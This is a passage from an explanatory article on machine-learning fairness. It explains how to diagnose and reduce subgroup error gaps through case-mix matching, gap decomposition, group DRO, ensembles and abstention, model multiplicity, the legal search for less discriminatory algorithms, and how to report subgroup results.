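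Much of what looks like noise comes from features that nobody recorded. Among managers in the census data, the model missed 41.2% of the high-earning women and 15.7% of the high-earning men. In other occupations, the rates were much closer, at 54.3% for women and 46.1% for men. Chen and colleagues suggest that the recorded features may explain managers' pay better for men than for women, and that dividing managerial jobs more finely could help. To test such an explanation, a developer has to collect the missing feature for at least a sample and see whether the gap shrinks.

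A model can also be too simple for one subgroup. For example, a straight line may follow a curve closely only where most of the data lie. More data of the same kind won't help, but a more flexible model will. Comparing two types of model on the same subgroup is easier than estimating bias directly, because the noise is the same for both and cancels out. Training a separate model for each subgroup is a less reliable check. When Chen and colleagues tried it, error rose for both groups because each model had less data.

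Debelak (2026), in *FairTree*, builds a similar distinction into an automatic subgroup search, which classifies differences in performance as systematic bias or variance.

### Selection and structural failure

The way people are selected into a dataset can distort a model without affecting its score on held-out data. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) simulated a dataset that included 80% of the people without the outcome in each of two groups, but only 50% of those with the outcome in the first group and 25% in the second. People with a true risk of 50% would appear to have a risk of about 38% in the first group and 24% in the second. A model could learn these incorrect risks perfectly and still pass every test on data gathered in the same way.

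Selection into the data does not harm an ideal model if it depends only on features that the model uses, because the risk for any set of feature values stays the same. When selection depends on the outcome, researchers can detect the error only if they know how people entered the data or have a sample gathered differently.

D'Amour and colleagues also observe in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that if a failure is structural, models trained in the same way should all have the same defect. Researchers can check for structural failure by testing whether a model that ignores the misleading feature loses accuracy on ordinary held-out data.

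### A gap that disappears after matching

Suppose a model diagnoses two groups of 1,000 patients each from scans, some clear and some blurred. In both groups, a clear scan points to the correct diagnosis 95% of the time and a blurred one 75% of the time. The model always gives the diagnosis the scan points to, which is the best it can do.

| | Clear scans | Wrong | Blurred scans | Wrong | Total error |
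|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 800 | 40 (5%) | 200 | 50 (25%) | 9% |
| Group B | 300 | 15 (5%) | 700 | 175 (25%) | 19% |

The gap of 10 percentage points comes entirely from case mix, the proportions of easier and harder cases in each group. If we weight the scans so that half are clear and half are blurred in both groups, the error is 15% in each.

Patients in group B still receive more than twice as many wrong diagnoses. Matching shows that sharper scans would help them, but retraining the model on the same scans would not.

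Case mix can greatly affect real test results. *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context* (2025) reports that a network for detecting an enlarged heart had an AUC of 0.811 on the standard test set, 0.751 after reweighting and 0.666 on matched cases.

### Why equal performance is an unreliable measure of fairness

In the scan example, a developer without better scans could equalize error only by having the model make more mistakes in group A. Pfohl and colleagues argue more generally that even with plentiful data that represent every group accurately, the best possible model usually performs differently across groups, because the best attainable score depends on the distribution of cases. Social disparities, such as unequal exposure to causes of disease, make those distributions differ.

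They use causal graphs, diagrams whose arrows show what influences what, to predict when performance should match across subgroups. The arrows can run from the features to the outcome, as when risk factors lead to disease, or from the outcome to the features, as when a disease changes how an X-ray looks. The table lists the four basic ways in which subgroups can differ. Its last two columns show what an auditor must hold fixed for the best possible model to perform equally in every subgroup.

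| Type of difference | What differs between subgroups | If the model doesn't use subgroup membership | If it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The mix of features | Features or model score | Features or model score |
| Outcome shift | The chance of the outcome, given the features | None of these is enough | Model score |
| Label shift | How common the outcome is | Outcome | Model score |
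| Presentation shift | How the outcome shows in the features | None of these is enough | Model score |

Even the best possible model can perform differently across subgroups in all of these settings when the comparison doesn't hold any variable fixed. Under label shift, sensitivity and the false positive rate should match across subgroups if the model doesn't use subgroup membership, because each rate compares only people with the same outcome. Overall accuracy can still differ. If the best possible model does use subgroup membership, its scores always match the actual risk in every subgroup, so a score of 30% corresponds to a 30% risk.

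The choice of metric can determine whether an audit finds a gap. In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) tested 117 chest X-ray models in each of two hospitals. None had a statistically significant difference in AUC between racial groups in either hospital. But the false positive rate differed significantly in 107 models at one hospital and 54 at the other, with median differences of 12 and 6 false alarms per 100 images without the finding, respectively.

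Both results can be true because AUC depends only on how a model ranks patients within a group. If one group's scores are all higher, the ranking stays the same but more of its healthy patients exceed the shared threshold. The pattern persisted in 299 further models, including some built on a network with random weights, so the cause is probably not something a particular network learned. Lotfinia and colleagues suggest examining the threshold for each group before retraining a model.

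### Testing whether case mix explains a gap

To test a proposed explanation, Pfohl and colleagues compare a subgroup with a reweighted version of the whole population:

1. Choose a variable V to hold fixed, such as the features, the outcome or the model's score.
2. Train a second model to estimate, from V alone, the probability that a case belongs to subgroup a.
3. Calculate average performance over the whole test set, using these probabilities as weights. The result, M_a, is the population's performance with the subgroup's mix of V.
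4. Subtract M_a from the subgroup's actual performance to obtain T_a.

If T_a is reliably different from zero, V does not fully explain the gap. Checking whether T_a differs from zero is a test of conditional independence, that is, of whether scores and outcomes are unrelated to subgroup membership among cases with the same V. When V is the features and the model doesn't use subgroup membership, the test shows whether membership carries extra information about the outcome. When V is the score, it tests whether a given score corresponds to the same risk in every subgroup.

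In the scan example, 300 of the 1,100 clear scans and 700 of the 900 blurred ones come from group B, so the weights are 3/11 and 7/9. The weighted error is 19%, the same as B's actual error, and T_B is zero. If B's error on blurred scans were 30% instead of 25%, B's total error would rise to 22.5% and the weighted error to 21.7%. T_B would be only 0.8 points, even though the groups would differ by 5 points on blurred scans, because most of the blurred scans belong to B. Comparing the two groups directly on blurred scans would show the difference more clearly.

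Pfohl and colleagues applied the method to California census data to compare racial and ethnic groups. The recorded features explained much of the difference in performance for models predicting income, but generally not for models predicting enrolment in public health insurance. Adding race and ethnicity to the insurance model's inputs also improved its predictions for nearly every group, which suggests that the other features lacked relevant information.

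A T_a of zero does not show that the model is good. Under covariate shift, any model that uses only the features has a T_a of zero when V is the features, however badly it fits, because cases with the same features have the same expected error in every group. Matching can therefore hide a shortage of training examples or a model that is too simple. It can also hide underspecification. If one hospital has more records in which two usually identical features differ, matching on that difference could remove the hospital's gap in every run, even though the error on those records still depends on the seed.

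The test also means little when the features almost identify the subgroup. The weights then fall mainly on the subgroup's own cases, so the auditor is comparing the subgroup with itself and T_a is close to zero.

### Dividing a gap between inputs and outcomes

An auditor can estimate how much of an error gap between two subgroups comes from differences in their inputs (case mix) and how much from differences in how inputs relate to outcomes. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) does this for the drop in performance between training data and new data, and the same calculation works for two subgroups.

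Errors on the same input can be compared only where both groups have such inputs. Cai and colleagues therefore define a shared mix that favours inputs common in both. If p_A(x) and p_B(x) are the frequencies of input x in the two groups, its frequency in the shared mix is proportional to

p_A(x)p_B(x) / (p_A(x) + p_B(x)).

In the scan example, the shared mix is about 58% clear scans and 42% blurred scans. The table divides the gap, in percentage points, for both versions of the example.

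| Part of the gap | B's error on blurred scans is 25% | B's error on blurred scans is 30% |
|---|---|---|
| From A's mix to the shared mix, with A's error rates | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| From A's error rates to B's, in the shared mix | 0 | 2.1 |
| From the shared mix to B's mix, with B's error rates | 5.7 | 7.1 |
| Total gap | 10.0 | 13.5 |

When there are many features, Cai and colleagues train a classifier to tell the two groups apart, then use its probabilities to weight the cases towards the mix of feature values that the groups share.

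Each part suggests a different remedy. In one experiment, a model trained to predict employment in West Virginia was 70% accurate there and 61% accurate in Maryland. The method attributed much of the drop to a change in how the features related to employment. The researchers had deliberately left out education, which differs between the two states, and adding it raised accuracy in Maryland to 70%.

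In another experiment, the training data included only people aged 25 or under. The method attributed most of the drop in accuracy to inputs that were rare or absent in training, and training on people of all ages raised accuracy in the general population from 66% to 73%. When young people were merely over-represented, more of the drop came from inputs present in both datasets, and reweighting the existing data raised accuracy from 69% to 80%.

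The middle part of the gap shows that error differs between the two groups for the same inputs, but not why. The cause could be a missing feature, inconsistent labelling or a real difference in the outcome. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that the division between the other two parts is somewhat arbitrary.

*A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) compares the problem to the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, which economists use to divide income gaps in a similar way. It notes that earlier methods for more detailed explanations require a known causal graph or other strong assumptions. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) tests whether a change in a few variables accounts for the drop in performance in every sufficiently large subgroup. It treats an explanation as potentially important unless the data contradict it, so with a small dataset,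 many explanations may remain.

All these methods analyse one trained model at a time. An auditor with models from several training runs could divide the error gap into parts separately for each model. The groups' inputs and outcomes are the same in every run, so if the parts differ between runs by more than sampling noise, the data alone can't explain the difference.

### When every run has the same gap

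In their experiments, D'Amour and colleagues use variation between runs to distinguish underspecification from structural failure. But a lack of variation doesn't rule out underspecification, because every run may learn the same easy shortcut.

In the model with two nearly identical features, training runs from both starting points relied almost entirely on the wrong feature, x2, once its values were tripled. Their squared error was therefore almost 3 in the 2% of cases where the features differ, and about 1.04 overall. An auditor would find a large, stable gap and almost no variance between runs. A model that uses only x1 has an error of 1.00 both overall and in the 2%. At a tolerance of 0.05, the two models count as equally accurate, but ordinary training would not have found the x1 model however many times it was repeated.

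To show that a stable gap is due to underspecification, an auditor has to build such a model. The auditor can remove or scramble the suspected shortcut and retrain, penalise reliance on it, or train several models to use different features. The auditor then compares the new model with the original on fresh test cases, using a tolerance fixed in advance. Other inputs may carry the same information as the shortcut, as they did in the kidney model, so the auditor also has to confirm that the new model no longer depends on it.

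Suppose the new model uses the same type of function, features and training data as the original and is equally accurate overall, but has a smaller gap. The part of the gap that disappeared can't have been due to unavoidable noise, a missing feature, too little training data or too simple a type of model, because the new model had the same limitations.

Failing to find an equally accurate model that avoids the shortcut is weaker evidence than finding one. The shortcut may be necessary for accuracy, which would make the gap a structural failure, or the training method may have missed a good alternative. Only the exact searches available for small decision trees and linear classifiers can determine which is true, and only for the training data.

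Whether a failure counts as structural can also depend on the tolerance for differences in overall error. Suppose the best model that ignores a shortcut has an overall error 0.2 percentage points higher than the best model that uses it. Strictly, relying on the shortcut is then a structural failure. But with a tolerance of 0.5 points, the two models count as equally accurate, and the developer can choose the one that ignores the shortcut.

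The table gives the usual signs of each cause. "More data" means more training data gathered in the same way, and "matching" means comparing cases with the same recorded features. Several causes can act together, and a cause can be present without all of its usual signs.

| Cause | Across runs | With more data | With added features | After matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harder cases | Gap is stable | Gap remains | Shrinks only if they make the outcome more predictable | Gap disappears if the features record the difficulty |
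| Errors in test labels | Gap is stable | Gap remains | Gap remains | Gap usually remains |
| Too few training examples | Gap may vary | Gap shrinks | Little improvement, or a larger gap | Gap may disappear despite the poor fit |
| Missing feature | Gap is stable | Gap remains | Gap shrinks if they include the missing one | Gap usually remains |
| Model too simple | Gap is stable | Gap remains | Gap may shrink, as it would with a more flexible model | Gap may disappear despite the poor fit |
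| Selection | Gap is stable | Gap remains | May shrink if they record what determined selection | Disappears if selection changed only the mix of features |
| Structural failure | Gap is stable | Gap remains | May shrink if they replace the information in the shortcut | May disappear if the features include the shortcut |
| Underspecification, different features in different runs | Gap varies | May shrink if the data separate the features | Unpredictable | Error on matched cases still varies between runs |
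| Underspecification, same shortcut in every run | Gap is stable | May shrink if the data separate the features | Gap may remain, because the shortcut is still available | May disappear, but an equally accurate model has lower error on the same cases |

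## Narrowing the choice among equally accurate models

When a subgroup's error depends on which of several equally accurate models a pipeline returns, more held-out data from the same source won't settle the choice. The developer has to add a requirement that average held-out performance doesn't check, such as a maximum error in the subgroup. If C(f) measures how far a model falls short of the requirement and c is the largest shortfall the developer will accept, the acceptable models are

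{ f in F : R(f) ≤ R* + ε and C(f) ≤ c }.

If this set contains any models, the developer can meet the requirement without losing more overall accuracy than the tolerance allows. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* concludes that enforcing such requirements need not reduce held-out performance.

Some people may still be worse off, because if overall error stays the same, lower error in one subgroup means higher error elsewhere. In the invented example with five runs, choosing run 1 instead of run 5 prevents 20 mistakes in subgroup C but adds about 18 in A and one in B.

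In a structural failure, no model meets both conditions. For example, a network that ignores surgical ink may score lower on held-out data. This may not matter in practice, because doctors using the network to help diagnose a lesion would not yet have marked it.

The type of model can also make a requirement impossible to meet. In the earlier example with four linear classifiers, a developer who insists that no combination of features is always misclassified has to use another type of model or add a feature.

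### Gathering cases in which the features disagree

The most direct remedy is to collect more cases that distinguish the competing models. D'Amour and colleagues relate underspecification to a lack of "positivity", a term from causal research for having data on every relevant combination of conditions. For example, if birds appear only in natural settings, the data can't show whether a label refers to the bird or the background.

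In the model with two nearly identical features, the features disagreed in 2% of cases. The table shows the model's weight on x2, the feature with no effect of its own, if the developer raises that share to 20%.

| Starting weights | 2% disagree, 30 steps | 2% disagree, 150 steps | 20% disagree, 30 steps | 20% disagree, 150 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, −0.2) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
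| (0, 0) | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.02 |
| (−0.2, 0.8) | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.05 |

Each step now corrects the difference between the weights ten times as fast. The models are also easier to tell apart in validation if the held-out data have the new mix. A model that divides its weight equally between the features then has an overall squared error of 1.10 instead of 1.01, while the best model stays at 1.00.

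A developer who doesn't know which features could predict the labels equally well can look for unlabelled cases on which equally accurate models disagree, and pay experts to label them. Data from several sources can also help, because a shortcut that works at one hospital may fail at another. Teney and colleagues note that a model can learn from data alone which features will remain reliable in new settings only if the data come from such varied sources or include altered copies of existing examples.

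Giving existing cases more weight requires no new data, but counting 20 unusual cases ten times each adds no information. Ganesh and colleagues used existing data for their balanced mix of women at the end of a training pass. When they combined this mix with an established method that also gives more weight to under-represented groups, the model overcorrected and became unfair to the majority. More extreme mixes also noticeably reduced overall accuracy.

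### Removing or constraining a feature

If the developer knows that x2 is the shortcut, removing it solves the problem. But held-out error gives little help in deciding which feature to remove. The best model has a squared error of 1.00 without x2 and 1.04 without x1, so a developer who removed the wrong feature would see almost no increase in error.

Choosing among equally accurate models requires knowledge of the task. In an example from Teney and colleagues, a model that recognises birds should rely on shape and ignore the background texture, but colour or texture may be more useful for traffic signs and some medical images.

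Removing an input also fails when other inputs carry the same information, as they did after researchers removed the time of day from the kidney model. A shortcut in an image is rarely a separate input that a developer can delete, though cropping sometimes works, as it did for the ink marks. *A²* (2026) also acts on the input, and points out that many other methods act only after the network has represented the shortcut internally.

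A constraint limits how a model uses a feature without removing the feature. A developer can require that predicted risk never fall as a clinical measurement rises, or penalise the model when an irrelevant edit to the input changes its prediction. These constraints rule out only behaviour that someone has specified in advance.

### Training for the worst subgroup

Ordinary training minimises average error, so it gains little from correcting mistakes in a small subgroup. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, which Sagawa and colleagues published in 2020, instead minimises the highest subgroup error:

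max R_g(f), taken over all subgroups g.

Training can give more weight to subgroups with higher losses. Suppose the two-feature model has weights (0.06, 0.94), and the developer has labelled the cases where the features agree and the cases where they disagree as two subgroups. The squared error is 1.00 when the features agree and 2.77 when they disagree. If training puts all its weight on the subgroup with the higher error, each step removes 10% of the remaining weight on the second feature, compared with 0.2% in ordinary training. After 30 more steps, the weights are (0.96, 0.04) and both errors are close to 1.00.

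Group DRO depends on the subgroup labels. If the cases on which the models disagree came equally from two hospitals and the developer used the hospitals as subgroups, both hospitals would have the same error and training would not favour those cases. If one subgroup has higher error because its outcomes are noisier, group DRO will concentrate on errors that no model can avoid. A flexible network may also fit every training case perfectly, leaving no worst subgroup to correct, unless the developer limits the size of the network's weights or stops training early.

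Kirichenko and colleagues proposed deep feature reweighting, a method that needs less computation. The developer trains a network in the ordinary way, then retrains only its last layer on a small set in which every subgroup is equally represented. This works when the network has learned the right features but gives them too little weight, but it can't add features that the earlier layers never learned.

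Recent comparisons favour group DRO where labels are available, with reservations. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) found that it generally produced larger corrections than last-layer retraining and improved average accuracy across groups on most datasets. The study suggests that this was because group DRO could change the whole network and use all the training data. In one artificial dataset, however, the correction raised accuracy on minority cases from nearly zero to only about half, and lowered it for the majority groups.

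*Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) describes the practical obstacles. Group DRO needs a subgroup label for every training example and a full retraining. Last-layer retraining avoids the full retraining but still needs labels, and a few minority cases may not represent the variety within their group. The groups become even smaller when there are several shortcuts. Three yes-or-no shortcuts and two classes, for example, produce 16 groups.

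A minority group may also change between training and use. Keeping the group's average error low on the training data does not protect it against changes within the group. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) therefore tests this case on new versions of three standard image datasets.

Published rankings of these methods warrant some caution. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) reports that its own method had the best worst-group accuracy on four datasets, using three seeds per method. It chose both settings and checkpoints by worst-group accuracy, so a developer without subgroup labels could not do the same. *BiasFlow* (2026) also notes that high worst-group accuracy does not prove that a network's internal features are independent of the shortcut. The network may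 still fail on a combination that the test groups don't cover.

### Choosing among finished models

Developers can also run the same training pipeline several times and choose the model with the lowest subgroup error. This is simple, but it favours models that did well on the test cases by chance.

Suppose that 10 models all have a true error of 15% in a subgroup, and the developer measures each on 400 cases. The standard error is again about 1.8 percentage points. If the sampling errors are independent and roughly normal, the lowest of the 10 results will on average be 1.54 standard errors below the true value. The model that scores best will therefore appear to have an error of about 12.3%, which is about 2.7 points too low.

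Models tested on the same cases usually have correlated sampling errors. A correlation of ρ multiplies the bias by √(1 − ρ), so a correlation of 0.5 would reduce it to about 1.9 points.

Choosing the best run does help when the runs' true errors differ. The table shows the expected result of choosing the best of 10 runs, again assuming independent sampling errors and an average true error of 15%.

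| Real standard deviation between runs | Winner's measured error | Winner's true error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 12.3% | 15.0% |
| 1 point | 11.9% | 14.2% |
| 3.7 points | 8.7% | 9.9% |

On their own, the measured results look impressive in every row, even though the first choice achieves nothing. The developer therefore needs a fresh sample to measure the chosen model's error, as in a search for weak subgroups.

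Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, tested such a procedure on fresh data. They measured gaps in selection rate, the share of a group that receives the favourable prediction, rather than gaps in error. For each type of model, they trained 10,000 versions, drew up to 100 at random, chose the one with the smallest gap on one dataset and evaluated it on another. They repeated this 2,000 times. The table compares the chosen model with the average candidate on the Adult data, where the task is to predict high income. Utility is the true positive rate minus a weighted false positive rate.

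| Model | What differed between versions | Change in gap | Change in utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | Training sample | −4.5 points | −0.011 |
| Logistic regression | Training sample | −1.7 points | −0.019 |
| Random forest | Random seed | −0.6 points | +0.013 |
| Random forest | Training sample | −1.0 points | +0.012 |

All four reductions in the gap were statistically significant by the researchers' test. On German Credit, a much smaller dataset with a small initial gap, no reduction was significant. The chosen model had the smallest gap on that dataset's new data in only 0.4% to 1.75% of trials, compared with about 1% for a model chosen at random from the 100.

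In *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025), Hays, Laufer and colleagues examined how many models a developer should train. They trained thousands of models on small samples from lending, income and employment datasets, then measured them on the complete datasets. The selection-rate gap often varied by about 20 percentage points across models, while accuracy usually varied by less than five. These are differences between the most extreme of a very large number of models, many trained on different samples, so two typical runs would differ much less.

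Their stopping rule multiplies two limits. One is the largest plausible chance that the next model will beat the best so far. After t models, with a permitted failure probability of α, this is

1 − ((t − 1)/α + 1)^(−1/(t − 1)).

The other is the largest possible improvement, which can't exceed the best model's remaining gap. After 100 models, with α at 0.05, the first limit is about 7.4%. If the best model has a gap of 5 points, the next one should reduce it by at most 0.37 points on average. The developer stops when this figure is too small to justify training another model. With finite test data, the guarantee also assumes that choosing from more models doesn't reduce the selection bias.

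In the experiments, the true benefit of another model was only hundredths of a percentage point after about 60 models, and often much sooner. The rule tended to require tens more models than necessary because it allows for the worst case. Hays and colleagues caution that commercial lenders use much larger datasets, where runs may vary less and training costs more.

Checkpoints from a single training run can provide candidate models with less computation than separate runs. Ganesh and colleagues found that the best of 50 checkpoints from one run was about as good, by their measures of fairness and overall performance, as the best model from 50 separate runs. But they chose the best checkpoints using the test data, so those models' small gaps between subgroups are partly due to luck.

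### Averaging the models

An ensemble combines several models instead of choosing one. A majority vote of the four linear classifiers is right for every combination of features, because only one classifier is wrong on each one.

Averaging numerical predictions from M runs divides the variance caused by independent differences between the runs by M, but it does not change what they have in common. When all runs of the two-feature model rely on x2, as they did after its values were tripled, their average does too. Teney and colleagues likewise distinguish ordinary ensembles, which reduce variance, from their own method, which is meant to select features that will remain reliable.

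Voting can even make a shortcut more harmful. Suppose that each run has a 60% chance of learning a shortcut that gives the wrong answer for a certain group. A majority vote of 101 independent runs then fails that group about 98% of the time, compared with 60% for a single run. Voting has removed almost all the run-to-run variance but increased the error, so an ensemble needs the same subgroup tests as a single model.

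### Abstaining where models disagree

Voting also hides how close the vote was. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, propose that an ensemble should give no prediction when its members disagree too much. They measure agreement by self-consistency, the probability that two randomly chosen models give the same answer for a person. If B₀ of B models answer no and B₁ answer yes, it is

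1 − 2B₀B₁/(B(B − 1)).

With 101 models and a minimum self-consistency of 0.75, the ensemble makes a prediction only if at least 87 models agree. The researchers trained each model on a different random resample of the training data, so disagreement between models reflects the limited data as well as any randomness in training.

For random forests on the COMPAS reoffending data, about half the people had a self-consistency below 0.7. For nearly a quarter, the models were almost evenly divided, so choosing one model effectively decided the prediction at random. The pattern was almost identical across racial groups. On the Adult income data, predictions for men were less consistent than those for women.

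The next table shows false negative rates. The simple ensemble combines 101 random forests. In the double ensemble, each of the 101 members is an ensemble, which makes the members more consistent and leads to fewer abstentions. Each ensemble's rates exclude the people on whom it abstained.

| Group | Single models, average | Simple ensemble | Double ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult: women | 5.3% | 3.5% | 4.9% |
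| Adult: men | 11.6% | 7.6% | 10.7% |
| New York mortgages: Hispanic or Latino | 10.1% | 3.3% | 8.0% |
| New York mortgages: not Hispanic or Latino | 9.4% | 2.2% | 5.8% |

Both ensembles lowered the rate for every group. In the Adult data, the simple ensemble reduced the gap between men and women from 6.3 to 4.1 points, but men's rate was still about 2.2 times women's. In the mortgage data, the gap grew from 0.7 points to 1.1 with the simple ensemble and 2.2 with the double one, because the rate fell more for people who were not Hispanic or Latino.

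Much of the improvement comes from leaving out difficult cases. In the Adult data, the simple ensemble's error was 8% where it gave a prediction and close to 40% where it abstained, compared with 17% for single random forests on all cases. Someone still has to decide the cases where the ensemble abstains, and men are more likely to be among them. Cooper and colleagues argue that abstaining more often for one group may be better than giving it less accurate and more arbitrary predictions. Whether it is better depends on how well and how quickly the alternative process works.

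They also report that most common fairness benchmarks show little difference between groups once they account for variation between models, and that many published gaps come from testing only a few models. This is strong evidence against drawing conclusions from one run. But a gap that averages out over many possible models can still be large in the deployed one. Abstention also doesn't help when the models share a shortcut, because if all 101 make the same mistake, self-consistency is perfect and the ensemble gives the wrong answer instead of abstaining.

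### The case for a less discriminatory model

If equally accurate models affect groups differently, a developer who accepts the first one has made an avoidable choice. *Model Multiplicity* (Black, Raghavan and Barocas, 2022) considers how developers can choose among such models and still justify their selection. According to its abstract, developers can pursue other values without abandoning their commitment to accuracy.

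In the United States, the argument draws on disparate impact law, which covers practices that disadvantage a protected group, even unintentionally. According to Laufer and colleagues, a plaintiff first shows a disparity, and the defendant can then argue that the practice serves a legitimate business need. The plaintiff can still win by presenting an alternative that serves the need equally well with less disparity.

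Black, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, argue that companies should have to look for such alternatives themselves. A company defending a model would have to show that it had searched reasonably before using it, and new regulations would make searching part of model development. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) adds that a successful search should not excuse an algorithm that nobody should use. It also questions whether "equal accuracy" is a reliable standard, because that standard assumes accuracy is a stable measure.

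Critics object that the search could go on forever. The stopping rule can show that further retraining of one pipeline would achieve little, but not whether different features or a different type of model would do better. Official guidance on cost has also been inconsistent. Hays and colleagues note that the US housing department said in 2020 that an alternative must not impose "materially greater costs", but in 2023 took the position that some additional cost does not rule an alternative out.

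Laufer and colleagues show that fairness and accuracy necessarily conflict only near perfect accuracy. This limits another possible defence, that any fairer model would be less accurate. Suppose two groups have 1,000 people each, and 300 people in the first and 200 in the second qualify for a loan. A perfect classifier approves exactly those people, so the groups' approval rates differ by 10 percentage points. Approving 100 unqualified people in the second group closes the gap and raises the overall false positive rate from 0 to 100/1,500, or 6.7%. If utility is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, it falls from 1 to 0.933. For any classifier with a utility of 0.933 or less, some set of decisions would therefore do at least as well with no gap. But constructing that set may require knowing everyone's true outcome, so the result does not mean that a company could train such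 a model.

Finding the smallest possible gap is computationally hard in general, even with complete information about the population. Laufer and colleagues prove that a close approximation is feasible in that idealised setting, so computational difficulty alone is a weak excuse for ignoring substantial improvements. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) offers methods for sampling equally accurate models and identifying the fairest.

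The comparison between a company's model and a plaintiff's alternative is harder to settle with data. If no two applicants are identical, someone can always construct a rule with perfect accuracy on one dataset and no gap on another by memorising the applicants. Laufer and colleagues therefore argue that a court must judge whether an alternative could reasonably be expected to work on new people. They also advise against penalising a company merely because it rejected a model that later proved less discriminatory. In their experiments on the Adult dataset, the search reduced the gap on average, but in more than 60% of trials the selected random forest was not the best candidate on new data.

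Cooper and colleagues' more basic objection is that choosing one model from the set only moves the arbitrariness to the selection stage. Two models with equally small gaps between groups may still approve different individuals. Additional requirements reduce the number of acceptable models but may still leave more than one. *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (2024) cites research by Ganesh that found extra requirements during selection did not resolve multiplicity in deep learning. A smaller gap is a good reason to prefer a model, but it does not explain why a rejected applicant was not assessed with an equally accurate model that would have approved them.

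### Reporting subgroup error

*Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* calls for wider reporting of how predictions vary between competing models. For subgroup error, the developer should state how many runs were compared, what differed between them and how close their overall performance had to be. The developer should also report the number of test cases in each subgroup, the spread of each subgroup's error across runs, and how they chose the deployed model. The table gives an example for the invented pipeline, with an invented result on new cases.

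| Item | What the developer reports |
|---|---|
| Runs | Five, differing only in seed; none discarded |
| Tolerance | 0.1 points of overall error, set before the subgroup analysis |
| Subgroup A | 9,200 cases; mean error 10.0%, range 9.8% to 10.2% |
| Subgroup B | 400 cases; mean error 15.0%, range 14.5% to 15.5% |
| Subgroup C | 400 cases; mean error 15.0%, range 10% to 20%; standard deviation 4.1 points, compared with at most 1.8 from sampling noise |
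| Deployed model | Run 1, chosen for its low error in C |
| Fresh test of run 1 | 44 mistakes in 400 new cases from C, or 11% |

The developer should also report the number of patients, if some have several records, and the number of models compared, including discarded runs. If the developer had chosen the best of 100 equally good models instead of 10, the selection bias in the earlier calculation would have been about 4.5 points instead of 2.7. A reader who saw only the chosen model's error rate could not distinguish these two cases.
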